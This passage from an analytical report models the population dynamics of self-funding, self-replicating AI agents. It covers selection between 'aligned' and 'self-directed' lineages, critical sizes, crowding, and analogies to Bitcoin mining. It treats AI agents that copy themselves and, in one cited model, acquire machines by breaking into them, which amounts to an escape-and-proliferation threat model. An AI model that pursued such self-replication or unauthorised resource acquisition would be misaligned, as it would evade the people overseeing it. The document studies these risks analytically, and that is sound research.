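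The average logarithm also determines which behaviour spreads when lineages compete. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply this principle to AI lineages whose members share model weights and infrastructure, asking whether natural selection would favour AI systems that help people.

The model runs in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting a few months to a year. In each cycle, a shock hits every agent with probability q. In a cycle without a shock, a "self-directed" agent spends all its resources on replication and leaves Y agents for the next cycle. An "aligned" agent spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, so it leaves only Y(1 − c).

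After a shock, an agent leaves S successors without human help. People restore some agents, which adds H successors for each agent they help. They help an aligned agent with probability t and a self-directed one with probability 1 − t. If a share a of the lineage is aligned, its long-run growth rate is

q ln[S + H(at + (1 − a)(1 − t))] + (1 − q) ln[Y(1 − ca)]

More alignment raises the first term, which covers shocks, and lowers the second, which covers normal cycles. If people restore only aligned agents and the lineage can't restore itself, the growth rate is highest when a equals q/c, or when a equals 1 if q/c is greater than 1.

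For example, suppose shocks come in one cycle in twenty and helping people uses 10% of an agent's resources. The best aligned share is then one half. With Y at 2 and H at 1, a wholly self-directed lineage has the highest expected growth factor, 1.90, but the first shock destroys it. A wholly aligned lineage typically grows by 75% a cycle, and an evenly mixed one by 78%. Alignment works like insurance, reducing growth in normal times but leaving the lineage with survivors after a shock.

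The insurance becomes less valuable when people help the wrong agents or when a lineage can recover without them. If shocks come in one cycle in fifty and helping costs 10%, selection favours no alignment once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it. But if people pay aligned agents enough in normal times to cover the cost of helping, selection favours full alignment.

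A lineage with little spare income may be unable to afford this insurance. Y does not appear in the formula for the best aligned share, so selection favours the same mixture in a rich lineage and a poor one, even if the whole population is dying out. If Y is 1.03 instead of 2, the evenly mixed lineage shrinks by about 5% a cycle. To hold its size, it would have to grow by about 9% in a normal cycle, after running costs but before paying for the service.

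Even if people fully restored every aligned agent, a lineage with Y at 1.03 could sustain full alignment only if that used less than about 2.9% of its resources. Without any human help, the lineage would have to keep 57% of its agents through each shock. The population in the worked example shrinks because it keeps only 51.5% in a bad month, even counting its 3% growth.

Lo and Zhao assume each lineage is large enough for individual luck to average out, which would not be true of a lineage of five agents. They also assume that agents in a lineage choose independently whether to help people, but copies of one model might all make the same choice. Lo and Zhao show that mixing then has no benefit, so selection favours either full alignment or none.

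Lo and Zhao found no record of events from which to estimate the chance of a shock, so they used illustrative values from 0.1% to 5% a cycle. Their model is more useful for comparing behaviours than for predicting how long a lineage would last.

### What protection costs

Using several model providers reduces the share of agents that one event can reach. In the worked example, suppose each provider has its own one-in-twenty chance each month of an event that kills half the agents using it. New copies keep the number of agents equal across providers. Expected growth is 0.4% a month whatever the number of providers, but typical growth changes:

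| Providers | Typical growth per month |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5% |
| 2 | +0.05% |
| 4 | +0.25% |
| Very many | +0.4% |

Running half the agents on a second provider is enough to stop the decline, but only if it adds little to their costs. For copies of the invented agent, the improvement is worth about 6.5 cents per day, averaged over all the agents, so the arrangement would be worthwhile only if it raised running costs for the half using the second provider by less than about 1.3%. An agent that could switch to a backup provider might avoid the loss altogether, but it would have to pay to set up and test the backup. Neither arrangement helps if demand falls or all the agents have the same software fault.

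Spreading agents across different lines of work can protect them against a fall in demand, but the safer work may pay less. Okabe and colleagues give an ecological example with two habitats. In the better one, numbers grow by 20% in two generations out of three and fall by 30% in the third. In the safer one, they always fall by 2%. A population does best in the long run if it places about 15% of its offspring in the safer habitat, even though it could not survive there alone. This lowers expected growth from 3.3% to 2.5% a generation and raises long-run growth only from 0.27% to 0.35%.

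Larger reserves help agents survive a temporary loss of income. If customers disappeared for a month, every hypothetical agent with less than $300 would go broke. Under the usual rule of copying at $600, about 44% of the population would go broke, and the survivors would have only about $100 each. If agents instead copied themselves at $1,200 and gave each copy $600, only about 7% would go broke. But this rule raises the break-even margin from 3.1% to 6.9%, so a population with 5% margins would die out even without the lost month of income, as in the earlier comparison of copying rules.

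Some desert plants face a similar tradeoff. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* describes a model in which seeds that sprout in a bad year leave no offspring, while some that stay dormant survive. If every seed sprouted, the first bad year would wipe out the population, but a seed that stays dormant misses the chance to reproduce if the year is good.

Lo and Zhao extend their model to lineages that invest in their own recovery. If people restore only aligned agents and this investment is productive enough to replace alignment, the best share of resources to invest equals the chance of a shock. If a shock hits in one cycle in twenty, the best share is 5%. Investing that much would turn 3% growth in a normal cycle into a decline of about 2%, so the lineage would survive only if the investment left it with more agents after a shock than before.

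## Checking for a minimum size below which the population declines

The calculations so far have used the same average surplus per agent at every population size. If agents earn more or spend less when there are more of them, a small population can shrink on average while a large population of the same agents grows. The size that separates decline from growth is the critical population size.

### Weak and strong Allee effects

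Ecologists say a population shows an Allee effect when individuals do worse because the population is small. The effect is named after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. Crawley and Tanaka recount that Allee and Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish in water poisoned with colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.

*The elusive Allee effect* (ConservationBytes, 2010) quotes Stephens, Sutherland and Freckleton's 1999 definition of the Allee effect, under which some component of an individual's fitness improves as the number or density of its own species rises. Overall fitness may not improve, however. For example, goldfish that protect each other from poison also compete for food, and the competition may outweigh the protection.

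An Allee effect is weak if a small population grows more slowly than a larger one but still grows. It is strong if a small population shrinks. Only a strong effect produces a critical size. *Allee effects and resilience in stochastic populations* compares versions of a model by the mathematician Vito Volterra, in which a strong effect takes this form:

growth per individual = s(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

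Here, s is a positive constant, A is the critical size, and K is a larger size at which growth stops again. With A at 20 and K at 80, a population of 15 dies out, while a population of 25 grows to 80.

Strong evidence for Allee effects in nature is harder to find than the theory suggests. In *The evidence for Allee effects* (2009), Kramer, Dennis and colleagues found conclusive examples among molluscs, arthropods and vertebrates. Invertebrates were usually affected because they had difficulty finding mates, and vertebrates because of predation. But ConservationBytes reports that Stephen Gregory and colleagues found only limited evidence of an effect on overall population growth when they looked across many species. Self-funding agents don't need mates, so any Allee effect among them would have to come from something else, such as shared costs, pooled reserves, a shared reputation or division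 of labour.

### A shared bill of $25 a day

Suppose a population of the invented agents relies on a common service, such as a sales website, that costs $25 a day however many agents use it. Each agent has a surplus of 50 cents a day before paying its share. With N agents, the surplus after the bill is

0.50 − 25/N

which is zero when N is 50. Ten agents would each lose $2 a day, and 25 agents would each lose 50 cents. A hundred agents would each make 25 cents.

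Fifty agents are enough to pay the bill but not to replace lost accounts. With account loss at 0.1% a day, each agent needs a surplus of about 31 cents for the population to hold its size. The bill must therefore come to no more than 19 cents per agent, which takes about 133 agents. The critical size rises quickly with the rate of account loss:

| Daily account loss | Surplus each agent needs | Critical size |
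|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | 50 |
| 0.05% | $0.15 | 72 |
| 0.10% | $0.31 | 133 |
| 0.15% | $0.48 | about 1,000 |
| 0.16% | over $0.50 | none |

In the last row, the population would shrink even if the service were free, so no number of agents is enough.

The critical size is also very sensitive to the surplus. At 0.1% account loss, a surplus of 60 cents before the bill would lower the critical size from 133 to 87, and a surplus of 40 cents would raise it to about 280. A year of one agent's accounts measures the surplus only to within about a dollar, so an observer could easily establish that a critical size exists without knowing its value.

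Even if somebody else paid the shared bill, ten agents growing at their average rate of 0.057% a day would take about 12 years to reach the critical size of 133. Paying the bill for that long would cost about $113,000, whereas launching 133 agents at once with $300 each would cost about $40,000.

The bill creates a critical size only if agents can't avoid paying it. Suppose an agent could buy an equivalent service on its own for 15 cents a day. Its surplus would then never fall below 35 cents, and the population would grow at any size. There would still be a weak Allee effect, because sharing the bill would be cheaper than buying alone once there were more than 167 agents, and agents in populations above that size would do somewhat better.

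The arithmetic is certain, but shared costs of this kind are conjecture, and the trials described so far include no figure for them. Of the five costs in Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, servers and outside tools look the easiest to share. Model calls, transaction fees and failed attempts mostly rise with the number of jobs, and model calls made up most of the spending in the Bottleneck Labs trial. Servers and tools billed by use would also leave little to share.

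### Pooled reserves and shared reputation

Suppose N of the invented agents, each with $300, put all their money in one wallet. The pool's average surplus is Nm, its reserve is NF, and the variance of its daily income is Ns². Putting these into the ruin formula gives

e^(−2(Nm)(NF)/(Ns²)) = (e^(−2mF/s²))^N

The chance that the pool runs out of money is therefore 47% for one agent, 22% for two and 2.4% for five. These are the same as the chances that all the agents would go broke if they kept separate wallets. Pooling doesn't make it more likely that at least one agent survives, but it keeps every member running until the shared money is gone, so an agent in a pool of five has a 2.4% chance of insolvency instead of 47%.

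Individual agents do better in a larger pool, so this is an Allee effect in the broad sense of the 1999 definition. But it creates no critical size, because the pool's total surplus is 50 cents per agent at any size. If agents lose money on average, a larger pool loses it faster. A single wallet also exposes every agent to the same theft. If the risk of theft is 0.1% a day, the wallet would last 1,000 days on average, regardless of how many agents depend on it.

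Experiments have shown agents giving each other money, but they have not shown that larger groups benefit more. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put language-model agents in groups of six. Each agent paid a daily charge and a fee for every model call, and the agents competed for three paid tasks a day. Agents in the main experiment's 12 groups made 86 transfers. Thirty-four of these went to an agent that did not have enough money for its next daily charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient was still running after the charge.

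Those gifts kept agents alive only a little longer. Across the 12 groups, agents earned 944 units of energy in 791 agent-days, or about 1.2 per agent per day. The daily charge took 3 units and model calls used about 1.9 more, so agents earned roughly a quarter of the energy they used. Every group had six members, so the experiment can't show whether a group of sixty would have fared better.

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) ran groups of five models as agents for 30 rounds and deducted energy for every token, or piece of text, that an agent generated. An agent with no energy stopped until another agent gave it some. When each agent aimed to maximise its own energy, none gave any away. The three smaller models survived every run, while the two larger ones lasted 14 and 5 rounds on average. When agents aimed to maximise the group's total energy, they gave generously,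 mostly to the two larger models, which then lasted 19 and 10 rounds.

The smaller models did worse as a result. One of them spent 29% of its turns giving energy away and lasted 24 rounds instead of 30. Together, the agents were active for 109 of a possible 150 rounds without gifts and 112 with them. The gifts therefore changed which agents survived much more than how many did. The comparison is imperfect because the different goal also changed which jobs the agents chose.

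A shared reputation might favor larger groups, though this is conjecture. A larger group might be better known, and a new copy that could trade under its name might avoid a slow start. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes markets in which agents trade as independent parties and build their reputations from proof of their own past performance, which a new copy would lack. A shared name would also spread the damage if one agent cheated a customer.

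### Division of labour in Crawley and Tanaka's model

The most developed model of a critical size for AI agents is Crawley and Tanaka's, published in October 2026. In their version without collaboration, described earlier, a population of a thousand makes a thousand times as many attempts to add agents as a single agent but also suffers a thousand times the losses, so its size doesn't affect whether it grows.

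With collaboration, all N agents work on one joint attempt in each interval of length τ. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN agents on average, where κ is a constant. With μ again the fraction of agents lost per interval, the growth equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

so the population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka call this required probability p_crit.

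To work out how success depends on numbers, they treat an attempt as a search through branching choices. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the number of paths to explore, so each extra step costs several times as much as the one before. The agents divide the paths among themselves and share what they find, which lets a larger group look further ahead. Each extra step turns the same fraction of the remaining failures into successes. Together these assumptions give

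p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate measured in a group of size N_ref. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, and each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. The gain from each doubling is then small:

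| Agents | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% |
| 32 | 12.2% |
| 64 | 14.3% |
| 128 | 16.3% |
| 256 | 18.3% |
| 512 | 20.3% |

The critical size from the formula is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a population of 500 would shrink too. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled tests, measuring success at each size, and repeating the tests for each new model.

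Larger groups may work less efficiently, for example because agents repeat each other's searches. If useful work grows as N^0.72 instead of in proportion to N, the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714.

If success instead levels off as the population grows, for example because every result has to pass through one checker, there may be no critical size. With the illustrative figures, the critical size is about 550 when β is 0.035. When β is 0.0259 or less, success levels off before reaching 20%, and populations of every size decline.

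In the last variant, congestion makes very large groups do less useful work in total than medium-sized ones. The population then grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents and shrinks outside that range. This makes 2,610 a stable equilibrium and 761 an unstable one, where a small disturbance in either direction tends to grow.

At 1,500 agents, the best size in this variant, the chance of success is 20.5%, just above the 20% needed. If the collaboration gain were about 5% lower, no population would grow. The variant also assumes that congestion is unavoidable. Crawley and Tanaka note that if surplus agents could sit idle or form separate groups, the work would level off instead of falling. A self-funding agent can't sit idle for long, though, because it still has to pay its fixed costs.

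### Applying the model to agents that pay their own way

Crawley and Tanaka's agents gain machines by breaking into them rather than buying them, which matters most for the assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the existing population. If one agent discovers a new way to break in, every agent might be able to add another at once, but the income from one well-paid job can't pay for a copy of every agent.

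Suppose instead that each success pays for 16 new agents, however large the population is. In the example, 16 agents would still grow by an average of 10% per interval. But 463 agents, with twice the chance of success, would add an average of only 3.2 agents, or 0.7%. Growth per agent would fall as the population grew, the opposite of an Allee effect. For agents that buy their computing, collaboration creates a critical size only if it raises each agent's surplus, as sharing a bill does.

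The main model, like the version without collaboration, leaves out scarcity, although a population with thin margins is likely to run short of customers early. The constant loss rate is also a poor fit, because if larger groups earn more per agent, insolvency becomes less common as the group grows.

The value of β is very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it from OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, one for security tasks and one for difficult web searches. They made ten fits, each to three data points, and described them only as a check that the results are consistent with the model. Neither benchmark tests whether agents can add members to a population, and OpenAI gave no error margins.

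On the security tasks, the fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other figures in the example unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,780 at the lower value and 88 at the higher one. In the plateau variant, no size would be viable at the lower value. On the web searches, β ranged from 0.113 to 0.328, which would give critical sizes between 23 and 45. The model shows how a critical size could arise, but these data can't be used to estimate it for any real population.

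The commercial trials discussed earlier tested only a few agents at a time, so their losses do not by themselves rule out a profitable larger group. Adding agents could help only if part of the loss came from something that improves as the group grows. The main problem in those trials was a lack of customers, which more agents selling the same things would not obviously solve.

### What coordination costs

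Agents that coordinate spend money on generating and reading messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, giving both the same tools, instructions and computing budgets. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse.

Results varied widely around that average. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent because its members could study revenue, costs and the market separately. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, reports that in 94% of the configurations used for checking, such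 a threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help.

The best agent on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026 completed about 16% of freelance projects acceptably, well below the 45% threshold. Teams of agents might therefore still help with such work, although the threshold comes from other tasks.

A team also has to earn enough to pay for its extra tokens. Kim and colleagues put the overhead at between 58% and 515%, depending on how the team was organised. If model calls make up half of the invented agent's $10 daily cost, a 58% overhead adds $2.90 a day. The agent would have to raise its income by 28%, from $10.50 to $13.40, to keep its surplus of 50 cents. With a 515% overhead, its income would have to more than triple.

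Hansen and colleagues measured this tradeoff directly in an experiment where agents paid for every word of discussion. Before each round, the agents recommended jobs to one another, which helped them avoid choosing the same job and splitting the reward. When discussion was removed, clashes over jobs in the groups that shared a goal rose from about 9 per run to 21. The agents in these groups still survived longer, staying active for 143 of a possible 150 agent-rounds, up from 112, because discussion had cost them more than they gained by avoiding clashes.

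Some results are more favourable to teams. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a coordinator and a few specialised helpers, all small models, can outperform a much larger model working alone. Most of the benefit came from the coordinator, and letting the helpers reason at length helped little or made the results worse. A self-funding agent could use such a team to do better work at a lower price.

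Each of these teams was designed to work as one system, so Crawley and Tanaka would count it as one member of a population. Separate agents with their own wallets may cooperate less well. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models had instructions to maximise their group's revenue, and they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped, but a population with thin margins would have to fund them.

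Division of labour is therefore well documented for some tasks and small teams, but it is still conjecture that its benefit keeps growing as the number of independent agents rises into the hundreds, and that this benefit exceeds its cost.

### How chance carries a population across the critical size

A population below its critical size declines on average, but chance can still carry it above that size or push a larger population below it. *Allee effects in stochastic populations* (Dennis, 2002) examines the probability that a population falls to a given low size before it reaches a given high one. That probability changes most steeply with starting size at the critical size, whatever kind of random variation the population faces. Without an Allee effect, random variation in individual births and deaths does not produce this threshold.

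The invented agents with their shared $25 bill show the same pattern. Near the critical size of 133, with account loss at 0.1% a day, the population follows approximately

average daily change = r(N − 133)

variance of daily change = wN

where r is about 0.0006 and w, which reflects income swings and lost accounts, is about 0.005. The chance that N agents grow away from the critical size instead of dying out is then the area under the curve

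y^(133b) e^(−by), where b = 2r/w

from zero to N, divided by the whole area under it. The curve peaks at 133, so the chance rises fastest there, as Dennis found. With b at 0.235, the results are:

| Agents at the start | Chance of lasting |
|---|---|
| 75 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 133 | 46% |
| 150 | 72% |
| 175 | 93% |
| 200 | 99% |

These figures assume that customers never run short. Without the shared bill, each additional founder would multiply the chance of extinction by 0.8, so the first few would reduce it most, and a population of 75 founders would almost certainly leave a surviving lineage. With the bill, the first 75 founders barely reduce the chance of extinction, and nearly all the reduction comes between 75 and 200. The critical size is the population at which average growth changes sign, whereas the minimum viable population is the smallest population with a stated chance of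 surviving for a stated time.

An observer might need years to tell whether such a population was growing or declining. On average, its distance from the critical size takes more than three years to double. A population of 150 would typically grow to only 167 in that time, a change that could easily be lost among random fluctuations.

Shared losses can push a population below the critical size much faster. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) notes that ecologists widely regard populations with a strong Allee effect as especially vulnerable to environmental fluctuations, which can drive them below that size. If one event closed half the accounts in a population of 200, the population's chance of lasting would fall from 99% to 5%. The 100 remaining agents could each be as capable and have as much money as before, but each would now owe 25 cents a day towards the shared bill instead of 12.5.

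## Finding the size at which crowding stops growth

In the examples with a shared bill, each extra agent helped the others by paying part of it. But each extra agent also takes customers from the others, which lowers income per agent. This effect, called crowding, can stop a population's growth at an equilibrium size, where every agent has a thin margin. Margins can also be thin for reasons unrelated to crowding, and then nothing stops the population from declining.

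### Two causes of the same 5% margin

Suppose 100 of the invented agents each earn $10.50 a day and spend $10. In a crowded market, customers spend a total of $1,050 a day on these agents, however many there are. In a poor market, each agent earns $10.50 a day however many competitors it has, and its margin is thin because customers pay little for the work or computing is expensive.

If ten agents die in the crowded market, the other 90 earn $11.67 each and their margin rises from 5% to about 17%. In the poor market, the survivors' margin stays at 5%.

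Both markets start with 100 agents earning 5% margins. With account loss at 0.2% a day, the agents need a margin of about 6.5% to replace their losses, so both populations start to shrink. The crowded one stops shrinking at about 99 agents, because the survivors then earn that margin. The poor one keeps shrinking by 0.043% a day, halving about every four and a half years, until it dies out. Even perfect accounts from the first day wouldn't distinguish the two markets. The break-even condition that Qu and colleagues propose can't distinguish them either, because it has no term for the number of agents.

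A dead agent's customers may not go to the other agents, however. Freelancers and ordinary companies sell the same kinds of work, often using the same AI models. Suppose customers spread their spending evenly over all sellers, and the sellers outside the population neither enter nor leave. The table starts with 100 agents earning $10.50 each in markets of different sizes, again with account loss at 0.2%:

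| Outside sellers | Agents' share of the market | Rise in survivors' income if half the agents vanish | Size at which the population settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 99 |
| 900 | 10% | 5% | 86 |
| 4,900 | 2% | 1% | about 30 |
| 9,900 | 1% | 0.5% | dies out |

In the last row, almost all the crowding comes from sellers outside the population. Even if every agent died, the outside sellers would still earn less than $10.65, the amount an agent needs. A handful of self-funding agents selling ordinary freelance work would probably be in this position. Crowding is more likely to stabilise a small population that has a niche mostly to itself.

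### The logistic model and free entry

The simplest model of crowding is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate per agent when agents are few, and K is the equilibrium size. If r is 0.33% a day and K is 100, a population of 50 grows towards 100 by about one agent every 12 days, and a population of 120 shrinks towards 100 about as fast.

The logistic equation assumes that each new agent lowers everyone's growth rate by the same amount. If customers have a fixed budget, the first few competitors reduce an agent's income much more than later ones do. Both models have a single stable size, but the population recovers faster from a large loss when the customers' budget is fixed. If the crowded population of 100 lost half its members, the other 50 would have a combined surplus of $550 a day, enough to fund nearly two copies a day. The population could replace most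 of the lost agents in about three months if the customers waited and the copies found work at once.

Economists reach a similar equilibrium by assuming free entry, meaning new firms can join an industry whenever they expect to profit. *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (Hopenhayn, 1992) models an industry in which each firm's productivity changes at random. Weak firms close, and new ones pay a cost to enter. Entry continues until an entrant's expected profits just cover that cost. Firms keep failing, but entrants replace them, so the industry persists.

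Self-funding agents would have a similar turnover. Suppose a crowded population settles at 100 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of losing its account each day. In an average year, about 62 agents would go broke and 36 would lose their accounts, and the others would make about 98 copies to replace them. Someone who followed only a few agents would see most of them die within two years, even though the population was stable.

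Hopenhayn's firms close when their prospects are poor, whereas an agent with good prospects can still run out of money. The cost of entry also works differently, because a copy starts when its parent has saved enough to fund it, not when an investor expects a profit. The equilibrium margin for agents is therefore the same as the earlier break-even margin for each rate of account loss. With customers spending $1,050 a day in total, growth stops at these sizes:

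| Daily account loss | Margin at equilibrium | Equilibrium size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 102 |
| 0.2% | 6.5% | 99 |
| 0.5% | 17.7% | 89 |
| 1.0% | 38.7% | 76 |

If customers spent twice as much, there would be twice as many agents with the same margins. An observer should therefore expect thin margins in a crowded market where the population loses few accounts, and can't tell from those margins how much customers spend. Wider margins at equilibrium would mean that the agents were losing accounts more often.

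### Two equilibrium sizes, at 20 and 80 agents

Crowding makes large populations less profitable, while a shared cost makes small ones less profitable. Together they can leave only a middle range of sizes in which a population grows. Suppose each agent's daily surplus, after it has set aside money to replace losses, is

a − cN − G/N

where a is what an agent would have left with no competitors and no shared bill, c is the income it loses to each member of the population, and G is the shared bill. Let a be $1, c be 1 cent and G be $16 a day.

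With ten agents, each pays $1.60 of the bill and loses 10 cents to crowding, so each is 70 cents short. With 40, crowding and the bill cost 40 cents each, leaving a surplus of 20 cents. With 100, crowding alone takes the whole dollar and the bill leaves each agent 16 cents short. The surplus is zero when

N = (a ± √(a² − 4cG))/(2c)

which gives 20 and 80. The population shrinks below 20, grows between 20 and 80, and shrinks above 80. Eighty is therefore a stable equilibrium, and 20 is the critical size. Crawley and Tanaka found the same pattern in their variant with congestion, but in the present example the limit comes from customers' spending.

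Now suppose a falls, because customers pay less or computing costs more:

| a | Critical size with the bill | Stable size with the bill | Stable size without the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| $0.90 | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| $0.82 | 32 | 50 | 82 |
| $0.80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| $0.79 | none | none | 79 |
| $0.40 | none | none | 40 |
| $0.10 | none | none | 10 |

Without the bill, the stable size is a/c, which shrinks steadily towards zero as a falls. With the bill, the stable and critical sizes meet at 40 when a is 80 cents. If a falls below 80 cents, agents lose money at every population size, so the population has no stable size and eventually dies out. A fall in a of 21 cents, about 2% of an agent's $10 daily cost, is enough to cause this.

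Without the bill, each death raises each survivor's surplus by 1 cent, so a shrinking population always reaches a size at which the remaining agents can cover their costs, as long as a is positive. With the bill, each death also increases each survivor's share of it. At 80 agents, that increase is only about a quarter of a cent, so the survivors still gain. At about 40, the increase cancels the gain, and below 40 each death makes the survivors poorer.

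The second population might still die out even if conditions later improved. If it fell to 15 agents before *a* returned to $1, it would keep declining, because 15 is below the critical size of 20. Without the bill, 15 agents would grow back towards 100.

A collapse of this kind can be slow. If each lost agent removes about $300 of reserves, the average decline from 80 agents to none would take about six years when a is 60 cents. When a is 79 cents, it would take 37 years, including 26 years to fall from 50 agents to 30. Chance would probably move a population this small out of that range much sooner, but an observer could still mistake the slow decline for an equilibrium.

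Slow recovery may be a warning. When a is $1, a population that falls slightly below 80 agents makes up half the loss in about a year. When a is 82 cents, a population that falls slightly below 50 takes more than three years to do the same.

The critical size of 20 also depends on how crowding works. If customers spent a fixed $1,050 a day and one agent could do all the work, even a tiny population could afford the $16 bill, and there would be no critical size. If each agent could instead do at most $11 of work a day, a small population would leave most of the money unearned. With account loss at 0.1%, the population would need about 23 agents to cover the bill and would settle at about 100.

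### Bitcoin mining, where survivors receive the leavers' share

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger, and the winner of each block receives new bitcoin and fees. *Elementary Bitcoin economics* (2022) explains that adding computing power doesn't increase the average daily reward, because the software adjusts the difficulty of the task to keep that reward constant. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) derives a single free-entry equilibrium for the network's total computing power. Computing power joins when the total is below that level and leaves when it is above.

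When some bitcoin mining machines shut down, each remaining machine earns no more bitcoin than before until the mining difficulty resets. In the meantime, the network produces blocks more slowly. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the difficulty resets every 2,016 blocks, aiming for an average of one block every ten minutes. Mining therefore behaves like the poor market for up to about two weeks, then like the crowded one after the reset.

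The best test came in 2021, when the Chinese government cut off electricity to miners. The Block's *Bitcoin's mining revenue per TH/s recovers to mid-May level* (2021) reports that about half the world's mining power went offline between mid-May and early July. On 3 July, the mining difficulty fell by nearly 28%. These miners left because of a government order, not because mining had become unprofitable, so the episode separates the effect of their leaving from the effect of falling demand.

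The remaining miners' output rose sharply. The Block's *These five North American firms mined 58% more bitcoin in July* reports that five companies that had barely added computing power produced 1,136 bitcoin in June and 1,802 in July. Marathon Digital (2021), one of the five, reported 442.2 bitcoin for July, up 66% from June. A 28% cut in difficulty would by itself raise output by about 39%. Luck, July's extra day, other difficulty changes and small differences in the machines running probably explain the rest of the increase and why the companies' gains ranged from 35% to 82%.

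The network's computing power then recovered, and by September it was up as much as 55% from its July low, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining* (2021). Higher income for the surviving miners doesn't fully explain this. DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) attributes the gradual recovery to machines that were moved out of China and restarted elsewhere, mainly in the United States, Kazakhstan and Canada.

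An episode in 2026 is better evidence that higher income brings miners back. *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7.76% cut in difficulty on 20 March raised the dollar income from each unit of computing power by about 8% overnight, and that idle machines returned within about 48 hours. Harper and colleagues can't fully explain why computing power had fallen, but they think low income had pushed the least efficient machines offline.

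Crowding can't protect miners from a large fall in the price of bitcoin. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that a standard unit of mining power earned $19.04 a day on 6 December 2026, about 27% less than a week earlier. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, an older machine earned $2.28 a day and used $3.31 of electricity, while a newer one earned 77 cents more than its electricity cost. The next difficulty cut, likely about 6.6%, would raise the older machine's income to only $2.44 a day. That machine would need a cut of about 31% to break even.

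The less efficient machines therefore stop first, and the industry shrinks without disappearing. Bitcoin mining difficulty fell about 20% from its October 2025 peak to June 2026, then regained most of the loss by October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

Self-funding agents would have less protection than Bitcoin miners. When miners leave, Bitcoin's software automatically passes their share to those who remain, but a failed agent's customers can hire a person, do the work themselves or stop buying. A miner can also switch off a machine and restart it days later, while an agent that has spent its reserve can't restart unless someone gives it money. A population of agents would therefore recover through births, which take much longer.

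### Coinhive, which closed as uneconomic

Coinhive let websites earn money by using their visitors' computers to mine Monero, another cryptocurrency. It kept 30% of the proceeds, according to the security company Sophos. It closed on 8 March 2019 after 18 months. Its operators wrote in a closing statement, which FXStreet (2019) reproduced, that the service "isn't economically viable anymore". They mainly blamed a drop of over 50% in computing power after a change to Monero's software, and a fall of over 85% in Monero's price in a year. Another software change was due the day after the closure.

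It is unclear from the statement whether Coinhive's own computing power had halved or the whole Monero network's had. If only Coinhive's had, its share of the reward would have halved while the reward fell to 15% of its earlier value, leaving Coinhive with about 7.5% of its earlier income. If the whole network's had, Coinhive's share would have been unchanged and its income would have fallen to 15%. Even if its competitors had halved their computing power while Coinhive kept its own, its income would have fallen to about 30%. No plausible number of departing competitors could have made up for the fall in price.

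Monero mining continued without Coinhive. Monero's difficulty adjusts, like Bitcoin's, so other miners could shrink to a smaller equilibrium. Coinhive probably couldn't, because a service like this has server, development and support costs that don't fall in line with its income. These costs resemble the shared bill G, since thousands of websites depended on one service that somebody had to pay for. When Coinhive closed, all of those websites lost their income from it at once. This explanation is an inference, since the operators didn't include their costs in the statement.

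Coinhive is a poor model of agents going broke one by one. Website visitors paid for the electricity, often without knowing it, so the mining never had to break even. Coinhive's operators also chose when to stop. They may have still had money and closed to avoid adapting to another software change. The case is better evidence that many small earners can disappear together when a shared service closes.

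### Measuring whether survivors earn more

An observer can find out why margins are thin by comparing the surviving agents' income before and after other agents disappear. If income per survivor rises, the agents were competing with each other. If it doesn't change, crowding within the population was not the cause.

Finding this size is much easier than measuring a thin margin, at least when the agents have a market to themselves. Suppose an outage unrelated to demand removes 50 of the 100 invented agents. If customers' total budget is fixed, the survivors' average income would double from $10.50 to $21 a day. The standard error of their average over one week would be about $1.07, so the rise would be obvious. If the agents had only a tenth of the market, the rise would be about 55 cents, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 105 days of the survivors' accounts. By then,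 new copies might have taken up much of the extra work.

The comparison can mislead in either direction. If agents disappeared because demand was falling, the survivors' income could fall too, even in a crowded market. If the weakest agents disappeared first, average income would rise because the low earners were gone, so the observer has to follow the same agents throughout. It would also help to compare them with similar agents in a market where none disappeared.

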